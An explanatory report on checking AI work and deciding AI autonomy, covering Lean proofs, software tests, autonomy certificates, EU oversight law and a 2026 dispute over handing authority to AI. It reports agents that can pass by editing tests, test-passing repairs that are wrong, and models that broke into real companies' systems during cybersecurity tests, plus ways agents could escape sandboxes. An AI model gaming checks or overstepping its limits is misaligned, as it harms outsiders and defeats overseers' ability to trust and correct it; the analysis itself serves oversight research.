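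OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. A person can easily miss a wrong sign, but Lean's kernel will reject the proof if the error breaks the argument.

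Lean code did not always cover what a paper claimed. By November, Buzzard put the number of results with Lean code at 290, and in about 38 of them the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to prove an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code instead proved a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code always covered a paper's claims, but a reader who assumed it covered the main theorem would have been wrong about one time in eight.

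A written argument can also be wrong when the Lean proof is right. Torres summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which shows that the Lean proof of OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but it gives readers no assurance that the written proof is correct.

Much of this burden comes from how people publish results. For ten results from August, OpenAI listed twelve formal statements and exactly where each appears in the code. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out, readers who want to check the translation can therefore read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. Authors can also check their work formally before anyone else has to read it. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how mathematicians can verify their own papers with an AI model,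 and Computational Complexity (2026) mentions a mathematician who held back a result because it was not yet verified in Lean.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues support a large, coordinated effort but fear that a rushed one would do lasting damage. If AI systems write the definitions as well as the proofs and nobody reads either, a proof checker can still verify the proofs, but nobody has checked that the definitions capture the intended concepts.

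### Tests and specifications for software

Most programs come with tests instead of proofs. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, so a passing test shows that the program works for that input. A thousand tests on customers with one plan would not reveal what the billing repair does to customers with two.

A formal specification states precisely what a program must do for every input. A proof assistant such as Lean can check a proof that the program meets it. Suppose the specification for the billing repair is "no customer receives more than one charge a month". The faulty repair meets this specification for every customer, including those with two offices, so Lean would accept a correct proof of this.

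A better specification is "each customer pays for every plan they have not cancelled". To make that precise, somebody has to decide whether moving to an annual plan cancels the monthly one and whether a customer may keep two plans on purpose. Writing the specification raises the question the agent skipped in step 4 and, if the writer knows enough to ask it, puts the answer in one line that a salesperson could check.

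Even a good specification may leave out something that users want. Con-leche is guaranteed never to accept a false statement, but a program that rejected every proof would also meet that guarantee. When Sutherland tried an older version of con-leche on the Riemann proof, the program could not process the proof because it did not support one of the constructions in the code.

Verified programs also depend on the unverified software around them. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified systems for coordinating groups of computers and traced 16 bugs to false assumptions that the verified parts relied on.

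AI-written repairs can pass a program's tests and still be wrong. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) re-examined repairs that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark in which AI systems repair faults in real open-source programs. They found that 7.8 per cent failed other tests by the programs' own developers, and 29.6 per cent behaved differently from the developers' repair. A difference need not be a mistake, but when the researchers inspected such repairs by hand, they judged 28.6 per cent of them certainly wrong.

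*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) found that the people who maintain the programs would have rejected roughly half of the AI agents' repairs that passed the tests. Some of their objections were about the quality of the code rather than what it did, and the agents had no chance to respond to comments as a human programmer would. The agents also dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. Even so, the finding suggests that passing the tests should not be treated as approval.

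An agent that can edit the tests can pass by changing them. The Riemann checkers guarded against the equivalent trick, changing the statement to be proved, by taking the statement from Mathlib and comparing it with what the code proved. A company can guard against altered tests by using ones that the agent can neither see nor change.

### Work without a checker

Proof checkers and tests need a precise statement of success, and a lot of office work has none. A manager who asks for a strategy, a fair reference or a tactful reply to a complaint cannot write down beforehand what would make it good. In other cases success is easy to define but takes years to observe, as with an investment in a start-up. An explanation, even in mathematics, is good if its readers understand it. Chaim Goodman-Strauss of the Museum of Mathematics told Quanta Magazine that one of OpenAI's papers appeared to have novel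 ideas but was "unnecessarily difficult to read".

Facts about the outside world are harder still to formalise, because valid reasoning from a wrong price gives a wrong total. Software can sometimes check the price against a reliable record. In the aquarium task, a program could check the arithmetic and look up the price of a child's ticket on the aquarium's website. Neither the trace nor the website shows whether the family lives in Washington State, which would qualify them for a discount, so somebody has to ask them.

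## How much autonomy should an AI system be given?

When an AI agent is unsure what people want, it could ask them or guess and carry on, and somebody has to decide which it may do. Researchers, companies and lawmakers disagree about how many such decisions to leave to the agent. They disagree partly about facts, such as how often reviewers catch mistakes, and partly about which decisions people should keep for themselves however well a machine performs.

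### The case against full autonomy

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face take the strictest position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond constraints set in advance. They examine how giving agents more control affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. For some values, benefits and risks both grow. A more autonomous agent can save more time, for example, but its errors can take longer to find and fix. For privacy, safety and security, they conclude that the risk rises with autonomy.

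Their best argument is about the step to full autonomy. Below that level, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders. A fully autonomous agent can write and run new code, which can create security breaches its developers did not foresee and might let it get around a safeguard. Actions that are safe individually can also cause harm in combination, so developers cannot prevent every problem by listing forbidden actions.

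They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when warning computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the mistake. The incident is a good reason to keep a human decision wherever an error would be catastrophic, but a poor argument for routine approvals, because the people who caught the error had a second source of evidence and strong reason to use it.

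The main difficulty is the definition of full autonomy. In the paper's table of levels, an agent is fully autonomous once the model "creates & executes new code". Claude Code and Codex do this routinely, often inside a sandbox, so the table's definition would rule out one of the most common kinds of agent. The narrower definition, which includes the wording about constraints, would allow a coding agent that cannot change its own sandbox. It is easier to defend, and amounts to saying that nobody should build an agent that can escape its limits.

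Mitchell and her co-authors find no clear benefit in full autonomy. Some people want artificial general intelligence to help with problems such as climate change and hunger, but Mitchell and her co-authors reply that people could build it and still keep some control. Feng and colleagues agree that the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but suggest two exceptions. One is work in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world. The other is work so complex that a user who intervenes would add errors.

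Whether a reviewer removes more errors than she adds depends on three rates: the share e of an agent's decisions that are wrong, the share q of those wrong decisions that she catches, and the share r of correct decisions that she overrules. She reduces the number of errors only if eq is greater than (1 − e)r. If the agent is wrong 1 per cent of the time and she catches 13.6 per cent of its mistakes, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did with dangerous commands, she must overrule fewer than one in 730 of its correct decisions to reduce errors.

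This treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If letting a bad decision through does 100 times as much harm as blocking a sound one, she can block almost 14 per cent of the sound decisions and still do more good than harm. Researchers can measure the three rates, but the figure of 100 also depends on what people care about.

### Certificates that cap an agent's level

Feng and colleagues would let developers choose a level of autonomy and have an outsider confirm it. Their proposed autonomy certificate is a digital document stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, on their scale of five user roles. It would work like this:

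1. The developer prepares an "autonomy case", which sets out evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher.
2. The developer gives the certifier this case and a working version of the agent, deployed privately for testing.
3. The certifier runs its own private tests.
4. If the agent behaves as described, the certifier issues the certificate. If not, it asks for a new version of the agent or the case.
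5. The certificate stays with the agent's metadata, where other developers and other agents can read it.
6. If the agent's model, prompts, tools or environment change, the developer has to renew the certificate, though minor updates may go through faster.

The certifier could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, or a company.

The billing agent's certificate might cap it at level 4, provided that it works on a copy of the customer database and a person approves each repair before it goes live. If the company later gave the agent access to the live database, the agent would need a new certificate.

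Certificates would also help evaluators decide what to test. Evaluators would focus on long-term planning for an agent at level 4 or 5, and on when and how the agent asks for feedback for one at level 2 or 3. Developers who combine several agents could use certificates to avoid a team of level 1 agents that all wait for instructions, or a team of level 5 agents that barely communicate and are hard to steer or audit.

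"No higher" is difficult to prove, because a certifier can test only some of the situations an agent will meet. Companies that often change the underlying model would also need frequent renewals. Treating a new model as a minor update would be hard to justify, because the model determines much of what the agent does. A certificate can establish that an agent asks for approval, but not that anyone reads the request, so a properly certified agent could have made the faulty billing repair with a signature on the change.

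### Automated limits in place of routine approval

Anthropic, with auto mode, and OpenAI, with Auto-review, have moved towards letting software approve most of an agent's actions. The argument for this is that careless human approval can be worse than none, because a manager who counts it as a safeguard may not add a better one. Software also does not tire after 50 prompts, and people would spend their attention on consequential choices, such as what an agent is for, which systems it can access and whether it may do something irreversible.

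Mitchell and colleagues (2026) conclude instead from people's poor performance that developers should treat the needs of overseers as seriously as the capability of agents. They argue that companies tell users to check an agent's work but provide almost none of the means to do so. If they are right, a low catch rate results partly from the companies' own designs and is a weak reason to remove people. But no experiment has yet shown that better support would close a gap as large as the 75 percentage points between Anthropic's testers and its automated check.

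Both positions hold that people should stop approving trivial actions, but it is harder to recognise which actions are consequential. The billing repair changes a little code, passes its tests and is easy to reverse, so a rule that sends only consequential changes to a person might well let it through without review. Whoever writes that rule decides which mistakes people have a chance to see. If the company that sells the agent writes the rule, customers need some way to inspect and change it.

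### Agents that reached real systems during tests

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

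Anthropic's incidents show that an agent with little supervision can keep going despite evidence that should have made it stop. They are also a reason not to rely on automated limits alone, since the most important limit was missing and the tests went ahead anyway. A sandbox protects outsiders only if somebody confirms that it is closed. Certificates have the same weakness, because they apply to a particular environment, which a misconfiguration can change without anyone knowing.

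Human approval might not have prevented the break-ins. A reviewer who believed that the targets were simulated would have had good reason to approve the attacks, because attacking was the task. Her review would have helped only if she had checked whether the targets were real, and she might not have been able to tell from a prompt showing a single command. Testing the network connection before the exercise would have taken less human effort and might have worked better.

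The incidents are evidence that agents can break out of their limits, and at more than one company, but they do not show how often this happens in ordinary work. The tests required the models to attack computer systems, which most office agents never have to do, and calculating a failure rate would also require the number of tests.

### What EU law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, context and level of autonomy. A provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Overseers must be able to monitor, override and stop the system, and to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 adds that deployers must choose overseers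 with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each action, so a human on the loop may be enough. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions to this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

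None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

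The delay happened partly because technical standards were missing. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one harmonised standard, on quality management. So providers still have no harmonised standard for showing that people can oversee a system effectively.

Many agents will fall outside the duty. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the uses in Annex III cover areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably be high-risk. The billing agent probably would not, even if it ran unsupervised for a week, because the classification depends on a system's purpose, not its autonomy. The amended Act mentions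 agents only in a list of codes for the bodies that assess whether systems comply, where "Agentic AI" appears under emerging technologies.

Article 14 is an imperfect fit for the agents that the duty does cover, because it works best for a system that produces a score or a match for a person to use or reject. An agent may send a hundred emails before anyone reads the first, so the power to reverse its output can come too late. The Act also requires a way to halt the system in a safe state, but stopping an agent while it moves customer records between databases might leave some records duplicated and others lost. To comply, the agent's provider would have to build in points where it can stop cleanly, and delay irreversible actions long enough for someone to object. Feng and colleagues' level 5 agent, which has only logs and an off-switch, would probably fall short because its user cannot override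 a single decision without shutting it down.

### Can a duty to oversee make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and public policy, surveyed 41 such policies and found two main faults. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The policies nevertheless legitimise flawed or controversial algorithms, because an agency can answer its critics by pointing to the human overseer. When a decision goes wrong, the blame can fall on the overseer instead of the agency that chose the system or the company that built it.

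Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to give evidence that the planned human oversight works, before using it. The public could then review the case. Green was writing about government algorithms, but the objection to relying on unproven oversight is probably stronger for AI agents because they produce much more to check. Mitchell and colleagues, who cite Green, likewise complain that oversight rules contain little about whether people can realistically follow them.

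Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively, so one reply to the objection is that providers are already banned from selling such systems if nobody can oversee them. But the article sets no maximum miss rate, and it asks only that overseers be aware of automation bias, not that they overcome it. A company could train its staff, install a stop button and still have reviewers who miss most errors. The reply would be much stronger if regulators required tests with planted errors, which would also provide the evidence Green wants.

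Johann Laux offers another reply in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023). He accepts that overseers are unreliable and proposes institutions designed on the assumption that they will fail. Democracies treat officials this way when they limit terms of office and let courts review decisions. For agents, this might mean rotating reviewers, having a second group audit the reviewers' decisions and publishing the results. These measures address the worry about unreliable individuals, but an agency could still use an elaborate process to defend a system it should never have bought.

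Human involvement can be worthwhile even when it does not reduce errors. A job applicant rejected by an agent may want someone who can listen, give reasons and reopen the case. This is a good argument for a right of appeal, and Green's findings that people perform poorly as overseers do not refute it. The argument supports Article 14 less well, because that article says oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and an overseer who rarely catches errors does little to reduce those risks.

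### The dispute of November 2026

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 25 November 2026, describes views inside Anthropic. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people. They reason that once AI demonstrably prevents disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control is irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they say should replace most human driving once statistics show that the cars are safer.

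Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. But he had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even where they make worse decisions than AI. Without naming Anthropic, Alexandr Wang of Meta had publicly opposed a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that people should have agency over the future.

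Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting AI complete specific tasks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that his examples of such tasks were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. Amodei thought more autonomy was clearly desirable in many of these cases, but said society might need to limit how independently AI builds its successors, and to slow some uses to protect jobs.

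According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address the earlier remarks. The report and the denial can both be largely true, because Mills described a consensus among some employees and Amodei was speaking for himself.

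The useful distinction between governing and completing a task blurs when one system completes the same task many times. An agent that decides a single claim for housing benefit is completing a task. If it decides every claim in the country and nobody can review more than a few, it also has a large influence on who gets housed. Amodei's earlier remark about life-critical cases concerns this middle ground, since deciding which patient gets a hospital bed is both a task and an exercise of authority.

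People could also lose control without deciding to give it up. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that within 5 to 20 years nobody will still understand finance, politics or science. At the United Nations Security Council in September, Altman similarly warned of autonomous systems whose decisions people no longer understand or control. An official who signs whatever an agent proposes because its reasoning is too long to follow has already lost some control.

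The executives' public positions are closer than their dispute suggests. Castro reports that Altman, like Amodei, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, and Constantin reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, sided with him. All of these companies sell systems that automate more and more work, so the autonomy they give their products is better evidence of their positions than what they say about free will. This applies to Anthropic too, where Claude already wrote more than 90 per cent of the code in September, according to The Straits Times.

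### Disagreements of fact and of value

Agents' error rates, the share of errors that reviewers catch, the reliability of sandboxes and the safety record of self-driving cars are all matters of fact. Someone who supports human approval only because it prevents harm should drop it wherever automated checks prevent more harm at the same cost.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. Suppose an agent wrongly decides 2 per cent of appeals against parking fines and human clerks wrongly decide 4 per cent. A driver who cares only about getting the right result should prefer the agent. Another driver might still prefer a clerk who has to give reasons and is accountable to an elected council. Amodei raised this second kind of concern when he wrote that people should not sacrifice self-determination "at the altar of efficiency or security". Maryland's governor,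 Wes Moore, whom Mills also quotes, raised it in religious terms, arguing that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity and not to agents.

Many positions on AI autonomy combine factual claims with value judgments. Mitchell and her co-authors argued in 2025 that risk rises with autonomy, which is a factual claim, and that people should always keep some control, which is at least partly a value judgment. If autonomous agents proved safer than supervised ones, the first claim would be false, but the second could still hold. Green's finding that people oversee algorithms badly is also factual, while the complaint that operators unfairly take the blame is about justice.

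If a company requires a signature so that somebody is answerable for the result, it can defend the requirement even if the signer catches few errors. But it should not tell customers that the signature keeps them safe, and it should give the signer enough time and authority to make the responsibility fair.
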